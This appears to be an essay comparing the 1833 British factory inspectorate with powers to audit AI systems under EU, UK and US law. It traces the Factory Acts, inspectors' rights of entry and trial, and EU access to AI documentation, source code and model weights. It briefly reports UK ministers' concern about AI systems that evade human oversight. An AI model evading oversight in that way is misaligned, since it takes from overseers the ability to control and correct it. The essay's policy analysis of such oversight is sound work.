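# The 1833 Factory Inspectorate as a Precedent for Auditing AI Deployments

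## Factory law before 1833 and AI in use today

In August 1833 the British Parliament passed an Act that limited the hours children could work in textile mills. The same Act created the factory inspectorate, four salaried officials appointed by the Crown to see that mill owners kept the law. Britain had had factory laws for thirty-one years, but nobody had been paid to enforce them.

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now raise a similar problem. Companies and public bodies use them to answer customers, sort job applications and write software. Legislatures have begun to set rules for these uses, but an outsider can rarely tell whether a given system complies. The inspectorate is one possible precedent for checking AI systems in use. How well it fits depends on what went wrong before 1833 and on what an inspector could examine when the offence takes place inside a computer.

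### The Acts without inspectors

The *Factory Act 1802* dealt mainly with apprentices, pauper children whom parishes bound to mill owners for a term of years. It capped their work at twelve hours a day, phased out night work, and required some schooling. Parliament left enforcement to the justices of the peace, who were unpaid local magistrates, and the Act provided no pay for any of the work. Each year the justices of a county had to appoint two "visitors" with no interest in any mill, normally one justice and one clergyman. The visitors could enter a mill at any time during working hours, but they could not punish anyone. They sent written reports to the justices' quarterly court, and a fine of £2 to £5 required a hearing before two justices.

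The historian Joanna Innes, in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, finds that justices in many counties appointed visitors at first. Appointments then declined, the remaining visitors rarely reported, and more and more owners failed to register their mills. Sir Robert Peel, the mill owner who had promoted the Act, was one of the few who continued to register.

Hutchins and Harrison (1911), in *A History of Factory Legislation*, judge the justices less harshly. Some did visit, though amateurishly. One reported sixteen apprentices in a bedroom he thought fit for eight, apparently without measuring it. The conscientious ones were defeated by the scope of the law, which limited hours only for apprentices. Steam power was moving the mills from remote river valleys into towns, where owners could hire local children instead. The visitors had no authority over the hours of these so-called free children,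 and paying visitors better would not have changed that.

In 1819 Parliament widened the law's scope, but only for cotton mills. Owners could no longer employ any child under nine, or work anyone under sixteen for more than twelve hours a day. Robert Owen, who ran the mill at New Lanark in Scotland, had drafted the original bill four years earlier and had included paid, qualified inspectors, but Parliament dropped them. Magistrates still enforced the law, and they could send someone into a mill only after two witnesses had sworn that its owner was breaking it.

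The MP John Cam Hobhouse said in May 1825 that "only two convictions had ever taken place" under that Act. Some later accounts give this as two prosecutions, but Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, has "convictions", so the number of failed prosecutions is unknown. Hobhouse was arguing for his own bill and had reason to make the old law look weak, but a mill-owning opponent who wanted the whole law repealed conceded in the same debate that owners had evaded it in many respects.

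Members disagreed about why the law had failed. Hobhouse blamed the lack of any power to make witnesses attend. Eleven days earlier, according to Hansard, William Smith had blamed magistrates' lack of power to inspect the mills. Ministers took up Hobhouse's explanation in 1825 but did not take up Smith's until 1833.

Parliament tried to keep mill owners from judging complaints against other mill owners. The 1825 Act barred owners, and their fathers and sons, from hearing complaints as magistrates, and an Act of 1831 added their brothers. The 1831 Act also made violations easier to prove. If a complainant showed that a mill's machinery had run at night, the magistrates could convict unless the owner proved that nobody under age had been working. Other changes helped the owners. The time allowed for a complaint fell from three months to two, and then to three weeks, and from 1825 a parent's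 word about a child's age was enough to clear the employer.

Hutchins and Harrison explain why complaints stayed rare. The informer's share of a fine was by now £5 to £10, a large sum for a mill hand. But only mill hands could give evidence, because outsiders had no right to enter the mills, and a Commons committee heard in 1832 that anyone who gave evidence could not find work again in the district. Many of the hands were also implicated. In seventy Lancashire mills, adult workers, not the owners, had hired about half of the employees under eighteen, so spinners who reported long hours might incriminate their neighbours or themselves.

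Obedience therefore varied a good deal from place to place. One witness said that owners in Manchester generally kept the law, but that those eight or ten miles away openly broke it. A meeting in Manchester in 1832 heard that nobody would have observed the 1831 Act if a private association had not prosecuted offenders.

### Sadler's committee, the Royal Commission and the 1833 rules

Campaigners in Yorkshire and Lancashire demanded a stronger law that would set a ten-hour day. Michael Sadler, a Tory MP, put forward a bill for it, and in March 1832 the Commons sent the bill to a select committee that he chaired. The committee heard 89 witnesses, about half of them workers, who described exhaustion, beatings and damaged health. None of the witnesses testified on oath, and Parliament dissolved before the bill's opponents could call their own. Even Sadler's allies admitted at the time that the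 choice of witnesses was lopsided. Hutchins and Harrison nonetheless rank the minutes among the most valuable surviving evidence on industrial conditions.

Sadler lost his seat at the next election. Manufacturers pressed for a new inquiry, and the government set up a Royal Commission, whose members toured the mill districts and took evidence on oath. The ten-hours campaigners expected the commission to side with the owners, but within about two months it reported in favour of legislation. The commissioners found that children commonly worked as long as adults, that many suffered lasting physical harm and went without schooling, and that the existing law was "almost entirely inoperative".

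Lord Ashley, who had taken over Sadler's cause in Parliament, proposed heavier fines, larger rewards for informers and prison for a third offence. Hutchins and Harrison observe that none of this would have persuaded a mill hand to complain against his own interest. The commissioners recommended officers who would regularly inspect the mills in person. They got the idea mainly from manufacturers who wanted their competitors held to the hours that they themselves already kept.

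In section 17 of the *Factories Act 1833*, Parliament conceded that employers had evaded the earlier laws, "partly" through "the Want of the Appointment of proper Visitors or Officers". The word "partly" is fair, since the 1802 Act was also narrow in scope and the mill hands kept silent. The Act's new inspectors could enter any working mill by day or night.

The rules they enforced applied to textile mills driven by steam, water or other mechanical power, with lace mills exempt:

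| Age | Rule under the 1833 Act |
|---|---|
| Under 9 | No employment, except in silk mills |
| 9 to 12 | At most 48 hours a week and 9 hours a day (10 a day in silk mills); at least two hours' school a day, six days a week, for children on the 48-hour limit |
| 13 to 17 | At most 12 hours a day and 69 a week |
| All under 18 | No work between 8.30 p.m. and 5.30 a.m., with some exceptions for lost time |

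Parliament phased in the limits for the younger children, starting with those under eleven in early 1834 and extending to those under thirteen in early 1836. Each Monday, a child on the 48-hour week had to give the mill a schoolmaster's voucher for the previous week.

The legally binding text of section 8 of the 1833 Act limits younger children to nine hours of work a day. The section's heading gives eight, as do popular accounts, including one from UK Parliament. The confusion probably comes from the weekly limit of 48 hours, which averages eight hours a day over a six-day week.

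### What an AI deployment consists of

The AI systems that people now use for writing, advice and office work are built around a model, a program whose responses depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. The organisation that builds the model, called the developer, sets the weights through training, in which software runs the model on many examples and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Engineers do not choose the weights individually, and a specialist who reads them will learn little about how the model will respond to a particular request.

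A deployment is a model in use, along with everything around it that affects the result. Suppose a bank in Leeds uses an American developer's model to answer questions about loans. The bank writes instructions on which subjects to cover and which to avoid, and its software places them before each customer's message. The bank also connects the model to tools, such as a search of the customer's account. Filters block some customers' messages and some of the model's replies. The model runs on servers, which may belong to a third company and be in Ireland. Users also affect the result, because two customers who word the same question differently can get different answers.

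The bank in this example is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. Sometimes the developer is also the deployer, as when it runs its own chat service. When they are different companies, neither may see the whole system. The bank does not usually have the model's weights, and the developer may never read the bank's instructions. Either can change the system's behaviour without the other noticing, the bank by editing its instructions and the developer by replacing the model. Responsibility was also divided in the mills, where the spinner rather than the owner had often hired the child, but all three were in the same building.

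An audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated standard by someone outside the team responsible. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes an audit as, at its core, a systematic evaluation, often against criteria set beforehand. A company can publish a code of conduct without showing that it follows it, whereas an audit, according to *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), is meant to show that the company adheres to a fixed baseline.

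That guide, written about the European Union's draft AI Act, also distinguishes legal requirements on how organisations act from requirements on the technical properties of their systems. An auditor might find the bank's paperwork in perfect order and learn nothing about how its system treats customers. The 1833 Act likewise covered both the mill's registers and the children at the machines, but an inspector could check both on the same visit.

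### A breach in a room, a breach in a computation

Breaches of the *Factories Act 1833* took place in particular rooms, and anyone who opened the door could see a ten-year-old tending a machine at ten at night. Parliament made use of this in section 24, under which an owner who let a child stay in a room with machinery for more than nine hours was liable "without any Evidence of the Employment of such Child". Ages and total hours were harder to see, but the inspector at least knew where to look.

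Suppose the bank's system gives worse loan advice to customers with foreign-sounding names. A rented server calculates each reply in a few seconds. A visitor to the office in Leeds would see no trace of the offence, and an official who travelled to the data centre would find racks of machines, probably working for many clients at once and under another country's law. Each reply might look acceptable on its own, and the fault might appear only when someone compares several thousand of them.

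The harm is often less visible too. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) contrasts the immediate physical harm of industrial machinery with the subtler dangers of AI at work, such as lost privacy and algorithmic decisions. The contrast is fair for injuries, but less so for the long hours that the early Acts addressed, which did their damage over years. The larger difference is that mill hands knew exactly how long the children worked, though they were afraid to say so, while the bank's customers have no way of knowing what advice other people received.

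The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, argues that workers face a similar difficulty, because an individual can hardly collect the evidence for a complaint if nobody can see inside the "black box". One answer it suggests is to reverse the burden of proof, as Parliament did for night work in 1831. But the 1831 rule depended on a fact that a passer-by could probably have established, that the machinery was running after dark. A rule for AI would also need some outward sign to trigger it, and it is not obvious what that would be.

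Jassem (2026), in *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new*, places AI in a line of inventions that have vexed politicians and regulators. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* concludes that effective rules address a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. The Factory Acts support this only in part. Parliament did regulate an effect, the length of a child's working day, but it used the technology to decide which workplaces the law covered. The 1833 Act applied to mills with mechanical power but not to weavers' cottages.

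The closest comparison is in *Auditing of AI* (2024), which traces safety audits back to industrial Britain and draws lessons from them. One is that different kinds of audit complement each other. Another is that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which wastes money and leaves people feeling safer than they are. The paper describes workplace auditing as developing after workers had formed unions and demanded better conditions. The 1833 inspectorate does not fit this account very well, because organised workers had campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the proposal for inspectors came from the commissioners, whom manufacturers had prompted.

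The analogy between factory inspection and AI auditing could fail. In 1833 Parliament responded to evasion of the factory laws by sending independent officials into the factories, on the assumption that an inspector on the premises could find the offence. It is still an open question what an examiner would need access to in order to find an offence involving an AI system.

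## What a factory inspector could do inside a mill

Under the *Factories Act 1833*, each of the four inspectors held several powers that most legal systems keep separate. He could make rules for mill owners, enter a mill to look for breaches, and try the owner for any he found. In 1844 Parliament took away the inspectors' powers to make rules and try cases, but gave their assistants full access to the mills.

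### Entry, questions and rules

Section 17 of the 1833 Act let an inspector enter any working mill by day or night, without the sworn accusation that the 1819 Act had required. He could bring whatever helpers he chose and question the children and anyone else who worked there. He could also enter a school attached to the mill.

An inspector could examine people under oath on the spot or summon them to appear elsewhere, and section 38 let him do this even if nobody had complained. This mattered in districts where mill hands who complained lost their livelihoods. A witness who stayed away or refused to answer faced up to two months in prison without bail, although the inspector could release one who gave a good excuse or agreed to testify. Employers faced a lighter penalty, usually a fine, and went to prison only if they failed to pay it.

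Section 18 let the inspector make any rules and orders needed to carry out the Act, and these bound everyone the Act covered. He had to make each mill keep a register of the children it employed, with their hours and absences through sickness. He could also demand other information about the mill's work and workers, and copy any records kept under the Act. A general order that he published in a local weekly paper took effect about a fortnight after it first appeared. Anyone who broke it faced the same fine as for breaking the Act.

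Robert Rickards, the first inspector for the Manchester district, soon went further and gave selected surgeons the sole right to issue age certificates. The youngest workers needed a surgeon's certificate that they looked at least nine years old, and Hutchins and Harrison report that dentists and cow-doctors were signing these certificates. The Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, at first refused to support Rickards but later gave way, and the other inspectors eventually copied the system.

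An inspector could not use this power to shorten the legal working day, because his rules had to serve the Act as it stood. He also could not order an owner to fence a dangerous machine. Heaton (1976) records in *The Evolution of the Working Conditions and Associated Legislation of Apprentices* that the Royal Commission had recommended giving inspectors that authority. MPs voted the idea down by 65 to 18. In the committee debate of 13 August 1833, reported in Hansard's *Factories Regulation*, Joseph Hume warned that an inspector who knew nothing about machinery might order fences that stopped it from working. He said one might as well appoint inspectors to stop girls from scalding themselves in large kitchens. At the same sitting, MPs voted 46 to 18 against cutting back the inspectors' other powers.

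### Trials and reports

A single inspector or magistrate could try a case under section 34. Fines ran from £1 to £20, but whoever tried the case could set a lower fine or let the offender off if the offence was neither wilful nor grossly negligent. Section 42 allowed appeals only against convictions for forgery and stopped higher courts from calling other cases up for review. An inspector could convict based on what he had seen himself. The Act's form for seizing an offender's goods listed two grounds for conviction, "upon the Oath of a credible Witness" or "upon my own View".

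Hutchins and Harrison call this a "remarkable blending of judicial with executive authority". Manufacturers had asked the Royal Commission for a similar arrangement, in which local officers would have the sole right to hear complaints under the factory laws. The commissioners thought resident officers would be too expensive and proposed travelling inspectors instead. Parliament let magistrates hear cases as well. A complainant often had good reason to prefer the inspector, because the 1833 Act dropped the earlier ban on mill owners and their close relatives hearing factory cases as magistrates. Heaton calls this omission inexplicable.

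Section 35 required a complainant to give the accused written notice within fourteen days of the offence, so someone who learned of an offence three weeks after it happened was too late to complain. The complainant also had to bring the complaint no later than the inspector's next announced visit. An owner who repeated an offence before receiving such a notice owed only one penalty.

The inspectors answered to the government mainly through their reports. Section 45 required each inspector to keep full minutes of his visits and report to a Secretary of State at least twice a year. The four inspectors also had to meet at least twice a year and make their rules and proceedings "as uniform as is expedient and practicable", since each might otherwise have enforced the law differently.

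The inspectors remained divided despite their meetings. Martin's *Leonard Horner* describes a long feud between Horner, a former linen merchant who was inspector for Lancashire from 1836, and James Stuart, the inspector for Scotland. The inspectors' reports also caused friction with the Home Office, which often told Horner to revise his. He refused at least once, in 1856, after writing that certain magistrates and manufacturers were deliberately flouting the intention of the law.

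### An imagined visit

Suppose an inspector arrives with a constable at a steam-powered cotton mill outside Bury at a quarter past nine on a November evening in 1837. He has the right to go in because the engine is running, but the gatekeeper keeps him waiting. Wilful obstruction carries a fine of up to £10, half the maximum for breaking the Act, so an owner with a lot to hide might think the delay worth the money.

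This time the delay is short. In the spinning room the inspector finds a boy of about twelve working as a piecer, a child who joins broken threads for an adult spinner. It is past half past eight, when nobody under eighteen may work, so the inspector does not need to know when the boy started to establish a breach. He questions the boy and the spinner on oath. In the mill's office he copies the day's entry from the register, which lists the boy as having gone home at six.

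The inspector orders the constable to find a room for a hearing, as section 44 allows, and the next morning the inspector sits as judge in a local inn. The Act requires a sworn complaint before he can issue a summons, so the constable swears one. The constable gives the manager written notice of the complaint and then the summons, which counts as serving it on the owner.

The owner says he did not know that the spinner had kept the boy late. If the inspector believed him, section 30 would require him to convict the spinner instead. The inspector does not believe him, because the mill's overseer was in the room, and fines him £5. Even if ten boys had been at work, the inspector could have fined the owner only once, because section 43 allowed one penalty a day for each kind of offence. The boy's parents may also owe 20 shillings, unless they can show that they were not wilfully at fault.

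The inspector may give half of the £5 to the constable as complainant, and the rest goes to a school for factory children. If the owner refuses to pay, the inspector can order the seizure and sale of his goods. The conviction is filed with the county's quarterly court, but the owner cannot appeal it there. The inspector closes the case about twelve hours after reaching the gate.

### The superintendents and the manufacturing rooms

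The four inspectors could not visit every mill often, so section 19 let a Secretary of State appoint superintendents to work under them. Thomas Howell, one of the first inspectors, called these assistants "a sort of factory police", according to Cawood's *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (2020). But the Act let superintendents enter only the schoolroom, the counting-house (the mill's office) and other parts of the premises not "used for manufacturing Processes".

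A superintendent could read the register but could not go into the next room to see whether the children there matched it. In an 1839 report that Heaton quotes, Horner described visiting a mill near Bury, where he noticed a girl who was working twelve hours a day and looked too young for it. Her father, who employed her as his piecer, admitted when questioned that she was eleven. Horner asked for her certificate only after that, and it was more than two years old. A superintendent could have examined the certificate, but without seeing the girl at work he would have had little reason to doubt it. An auditor who is allowed to read a bank's policies on its AI system but not to test the system is in much the same position.

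It is not clear why Parliament kept the superintendents away from the machines. After the clause on inspectors' powers, MPs took up what appears, from its position in the bill, to be the clause on superintendents. It passed by 44 votes to 31, a much narrower margin than the votes before it, but Hansard records no speeches on it. Owners may have objected to junior officials walking among their machines.

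Some superintendents proved untrustworthy. Cawood finds that Horner had five superintendents by the end of 1836, and that two received official cautions in 1837 for refusing to carry out his instructions. One had been slow to account for money from fines, and the other seemed to be pocketing it. Barring superintendents from the spinning rooms did not prevent this, because the money they handled came from cases that had already ended in a fine.

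### What changed in 1844

UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1844* took effect that October. It renamed the superintendents sub-inspectors and redistributed the powers:

| Power | Inspector, 1833 | Superintendent, 1833 | Inspector, 1844 | Sub-inspector, 1844 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the manufacturing rooms | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the mill's registers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make rules for mill owners | Yes | No | Only in a few matters | No |
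| Try cases and impose fines | Yes | No | No | No |

In section 3, Parliament let both inspectors and sub-inspectors enter every part of a factory whenever anyone was at work there and, during the day, any place they had reason to believe was a factory. Hutchins and Harrison say Parliament granted this wider right of entry because the lack of it had greatly hindered the superintendents.

Inspectors could now insist on questioning people alone, which must have helped with workers who were afraid to speak in front of an overseer. They could also question anyone who had worked in a factory in the previous two months. Hiding a child from an officer, or knowingly delaying him at the door, now counted as wilful obstruction. Anyone who opened or took over a factory had a month to notify the inspectors' new London office. The 1833 Act had not required owners to report that a mill existed.

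Barrie (2020) describes how Charles Patrick, a sub-inspector at Rochdale from the 1850s, used these powers. Patrick disguised himself as a tramp and waited in a doorway near one mill as workers arrived early. Once they had gone in, but before the legal starting time, he revealed himself and caught the owner. A superintendent in the 1830s could have waited there too, but he could not have followed the workers to their machines.

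Section 2 of the 1844 Act barred inspectors from acting as magistrates. The Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, gave no reason for this in his speech introducing the bill, reported in Hansard's *Employment of Children in Factories*. Hutchins and Harrison write that the power to judge had "proved an embarrassment" to the inspectors in their proper work. Martin adds that Parliament sometimes removed powers at the inspectors' own request. An inspector might have wanted to give this one up because he depended on owners to answer his questions and take his advice, and their cooperation must have been harder to get when he might be trying them the next morning with no appeal.

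The same section ended the inspectors' general power to make rules, probably because they needed it less. They had turned their working methods into regulations, which according to Martin went into the 1844 Act. Cawood states that Horner drafted the Act. Rickards's system of chosen surgeons, for instance, which had begun as one inspector's disputed experiment, became section 8. The Act also covered matters that the inspectors' rules could not, requiring owners to fence dangerous machinery and counting the twelve-hour day from when the first protected worker started in the morning.

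Section 6 let the Secretary of State make regulations for running the inspectors' office and for the duties of its staff, and these bound only the staff. Hutchins and Harrison say that the section transferred the rule-making power to him, but its text is narrower than that. Inspectors kept a few specific powers, such as appointing the surgeons and approving the public clock by which a mill kept its hours. Any other new rule for mill owners now needed an Act of Parliament.

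Mill owners gained a fairer hearing. The inspector who accused them no longer judged the case, and they could read most of their obligations in a statute that was the same in every district. Parliament also tried to make the magistrates fit to hear the cases it was returning to them. It required two magistrates to hear a case instead of one, and it again barred factory owners and their fathers, sons and brothers from hearing these cases.

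The inspectors lost control over what happened after they found a breach. In one of Patrick's cases, a mill owner accused of starting work before six in the morning won by showing that he ran the mill by one parish church's clock, while Patrick had set his watch by another's. Under the 1833 Act, an inspector could have decided himself which clock to use, and the owner could not have appealed.

Horner came to miss that authority. In 1850 a bench of magistrates refused to convict an owner who had left high overhead shafts unfenced. Horner angrily demanded that the Home Secretary condemn the decision as illegal, but the Home Secretary did not. Martin reports that Horner often behaved as if he still had all his old powers. Long after reliable birth certificates were available, he went on telling his surgeons to judge children by their strength and appearance and to accept documents only in disputed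 cases. Martin thinks he probably had no right to insist on this. The surgeons had little reason to argue, since section 8 let him cancel their appointments.

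## Who may demand access to an AI system

Parliament gave factory inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent. Officials in the European Union (EU) now have comparable rights over AI systems, and in some respects stronger ones. In Britain and the United States, officials mostly need a developer's permission to test its models. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so EU officials often have to use their powers on companies whose staff and computers are on another continent.

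### AI systems under EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A system is what people use, such as the bank's loan adviser. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and thousands of systems may rely on the same one. National bodies called market surveillance authorities check most systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, checks general-purpose models through its AI Office.

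The national authorities' powers come mainly from an earlier law on product checks, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Article 14 lists the minimum powers every member state must give its authorities. Officials can start an investigation without a complaint, inspect unannounced, and enter any premises a company uses for business. They can demand and copy documents and technical data in whatever form the company keeps them. They can also buy a product under a false identity and take it apart. If a company fails to correct a fault, they can ban the product or order its recall, whereas a factory inspector could fine an owner but not close the mill.

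*Article 74* of the EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, extends these powers to AI systems. It adds two rights of access for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes some uses in education and the courts. The authority can have "full access" to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. It can also see the source code, but only if it both needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements and has exhausted the checks it can make with documents and data or found them insufficient.

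The Act calls a developer a "provider", but the term also covers a company that has a system built and puts it into service under its own name. The bank might therefore be both the provider and the deployer of its loan adviser. If so, it would have to open its files in both roles.

A factory inspector could look at the children before the register, whereas an authority using Article 74 of the EU AI Act starts with the documentation and reaches the source code last. The article does not mention model weights, so an authority that wanted them would have to argue that they fall under its general power to demand technical data.

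Regulation 2019/1020 also lets each member state decide whether its officials may act directly or must first apply to a court. Inspectors might therefore wait longer in some countries than in others, and a delay could give a company time to change what they plan to inspect. The 1833 Act did not require inspectors to get court approval.

### Inspecting from a distance

Article 74(5) lets authorities carry out unannounced inspections and undercover purchases remotely. It does not cover the power to enter premises, which requires physical presence.

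The undercover purchase is easy to adapt to AI. An official could open accounts with the bank under a hundred different surnames, ask the same question about a loan each time, and compare the answers. She would not need the bank's permission or have to leave her desk. Charles Patrick's tramp disguise worked in much the same way, but he could then follow the workers inside. The official would see only what any customer sees.

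It is less clear how a remote inspection could be unannounced. The official would need a login from the company to read the system's instructions or examine its filters. A gatekeeper in Bury might delay an inspector for a few minutes while someone hid the children, but a company could take much longer to set up an account, and Article 74 sets no deadline for doing so.

For now, the national authorities have few requirements to check systems against. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and that the EU has postponed the duties on these systems to 2 December 2027 for some types and 2 August 2028 for others. The right to source code depends on the postponed technical requirements, so an authority could hardly use it before they take effect. The postponement does not cover the Act's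 outright prohibitions.

The last of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply four years after the Act entered into force, compared with about two and a half years for the last of the 1833 limits.

### The AI Office as inspector

The AI Office supervises some systems instead of the national authorities. Under *Article 75*, in the European Commission's amended text, the Office alone supervises a system whose provider also built the general-purpose model inside it, such as a developer's own chat service. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include many systems that banks and police forces provide. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, the Office's new powers over these systems begin on 2 August 2026.

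The new *Article 75a* is the closest thing in EU law to the powers of the 1833 inspectors. The Office's officials may enter a company's business premises, examine and copy its records, and ask staff to explain them. They may seal rooms and files during the inspection. If anyone obstructs them, the national authority must help, calling the police if necessary. The Office can do all this on its own initiative, before it opens a formal investigation. It can also order a company to keep data that might later serve as evidence, much as an inspector could order a mill to keep a register.

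The AI Office has weaker powers over individuals than the 1833 inspectors had. It can ask an engineer for an explanation and record the reply, but Article 75a does not provide for taking answers under oath or imprisoning people who refuse to answer. But companies have less to gain from stalling than mill owners did. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes that the Office can impose periodic penalty payments, which add up until a company complies. A mill owner who kept an inspector waiting risked only a single fine.

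Companies also have safeguards that mill owners lacked. The Office must tell the company what the inspection is about and inform the national authority before the inspection begins. If national law requires a judge's approval, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision.

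Suppose in late 2028 a bank in Dublin uses an American developer's model to score loan applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. Customers complain that the scores are biased. Article 74 gives the case to Ireland's financial supervisor, because the deployer is a bank. Its officials visit unannounced and copy the bank's test records and its instructions to the model. They begin to suspect that the model itself is biased, but the bank does not have the weights, and the developer in California does not answer their letters.

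The officials can then send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75. The Office must obtain the information and, within 30 days, pass on whatever it considers relevant. The supervisor in Dublin has to trust the Office's selection and never examines the model, whereas the inspector in the imagined visit to Bury saw all his evidence himself in one evening.

### General-purpose models

The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models also dates from 2 August 2026 and applies to developers wherever they are headquartered, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). *Article 91* (European Commission edition) lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model itself.

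Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information the foundation of the arrangement. Without reliable facts about what a model can do and how the developer trained it, the Office cannot tell whether the developer is meeting its obligations. The Office can then evaluate the model if the information it received is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. An investigation of such risks would typically follow an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Before starting any evaluation, the Office must consult a board of member state representatives.

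*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the European Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the servers that run it when evaluating the model. The Commission's examiners may inspect and alter the system's state while interacting with it. They may have every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

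The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs that record what the examiners do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Parliament dealt with a similar problem in 1844, when it let inspectors insist on questioning workers alone. An overseer who listened in could learn what the inspector suspected, just as a developer could learn what the examiners suspected by reading their test questions.

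Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions entering premises. This may not matter much for a model, since the examiners can do most of their work remotely. But they need the developer to give them access, and the Commission's request must state its purpose, its reasons and a deadline, so the developer will know about the evaluation in advance. Article 75a partly addresses this. If the developer runs its own chat service on the model, the Office can visit the developer's EU premises to inspect the service.

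| Power | Inspector, 1833 | EU: AI systems | EU: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter premises | Any working mill, day or night | Yes, unannounced; some countries may require a court's approval | Not under Articles 91 and 92 |
| Examine the thing itself | Watch the children at work | Undercover purchases; training data; source code as a last resort | Tests on the model, with access to weights, code and servers |
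| Question people | On oath, with prison for refusal | The AI Office may question staff during an inspection | Requests for information go to the company |
| See records | Require a register and copy it | Demand and copy documents; the AI Office can order data kept | Demand documentation and further information |
| Impose a sanction | Try the case and fine the owner | Order a correction, fine the company, or ban or recall the system | Fine the developer or keep the model off the market |

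The Commission has recombined some of the functions that Parliament separated in 1844, a change the last row does not show. It adopted the detailed rules for its own evaluations, carries out the evaluations, and decides whether to fine the developer.

A developer has a better chance to defend itself than a mill owner had. The 2026 regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing, and the right to see the documents cited in them, except for other parties' secrets. The developer can then challenge a fine in court, whereas a mill owner could not appeal an inspector's conviction for overworking a child. In an emergency, when a model threatens serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep it off the market based on an apparent breach, before opening proceedings.

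### Testing by consent in Britain

British officials have no comparable rights over AI models. The AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests the most advanced models and has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). But developers choose whether to give it access. The visitors whom magistrates appointed under the 1802 Act were in almost the opposite position, with a legal right to enter the mills but little idea of what to do there.

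Narayan told MPs in October 2026 that the government could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks. On the same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. They wanted the bill to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight, and were also considering how companies should report serious incidents and near misses.

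A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way for the government to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would consult industry and fill in the details through secondary legislation, made under powers that an Act gives them.

Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On this reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. If a British energy company used an American model, for instance, the developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill. Smith opposes the clause and has reason to stress its reach, but the two readings are compatible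 because a clause intended for cyber incidents could still be broad enough to cover a foreign developer. Much would depend on the secondary legislation.

*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that the existing arrangements are inadequate because the Institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the Institute will see a new model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if it thinks a model dangerous and the developer does not. The report lists ten gaps in British law, including no statutory powers to examine models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims, and no power to stop a deployment.

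In early December Britain's Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing of advanced AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that a British law would do little to restrain an industry concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain might lose access to the models it needs to defend itself if it acted alone. A day earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before their commercial release, as happens with aircraft and medicines.

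Some evidence supports Reynolds's worry. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no law of the kind Reynolds opposes when those releases were delayed or withheld. The four-point gap between Britain and the EU is at best a rough guide to how much such a law would affect releases, because the two also differ in market size and in other regulations.

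### Agreements and disclosure in the United States

Although most leading Western developers are based in the United States, the US government also tests their models by agreement. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) traces the arrangement to memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with a federal testing institute in August 2024. Microsoft, Google and xAI had made similar agreements by May 2026. An executive order published that June addresses the risks of advanced AI but expressly does not authorise mandatory government clearance for new models.

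Under California's SB 53, passed in 2025, developers of the most advanced AI models design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state can check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this approach "trust but verify" in their paper *Trust but Verify*. The law has inspired similar ones in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois.

According to Perez, the state laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but do not let officials interrupt a running system. Officials therefore rely heavily on what the developer sends them. Even a superintendent under the 1833 Act was in a somewhat stronger position, because he could visit the mill and open its register himself. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step. They want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to build up its capacity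 to evaluate models.

Congress has so far left the matter to these agreements and state laws. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, concerns the power to stop AI systems. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the idea, but no federal statute requires it.

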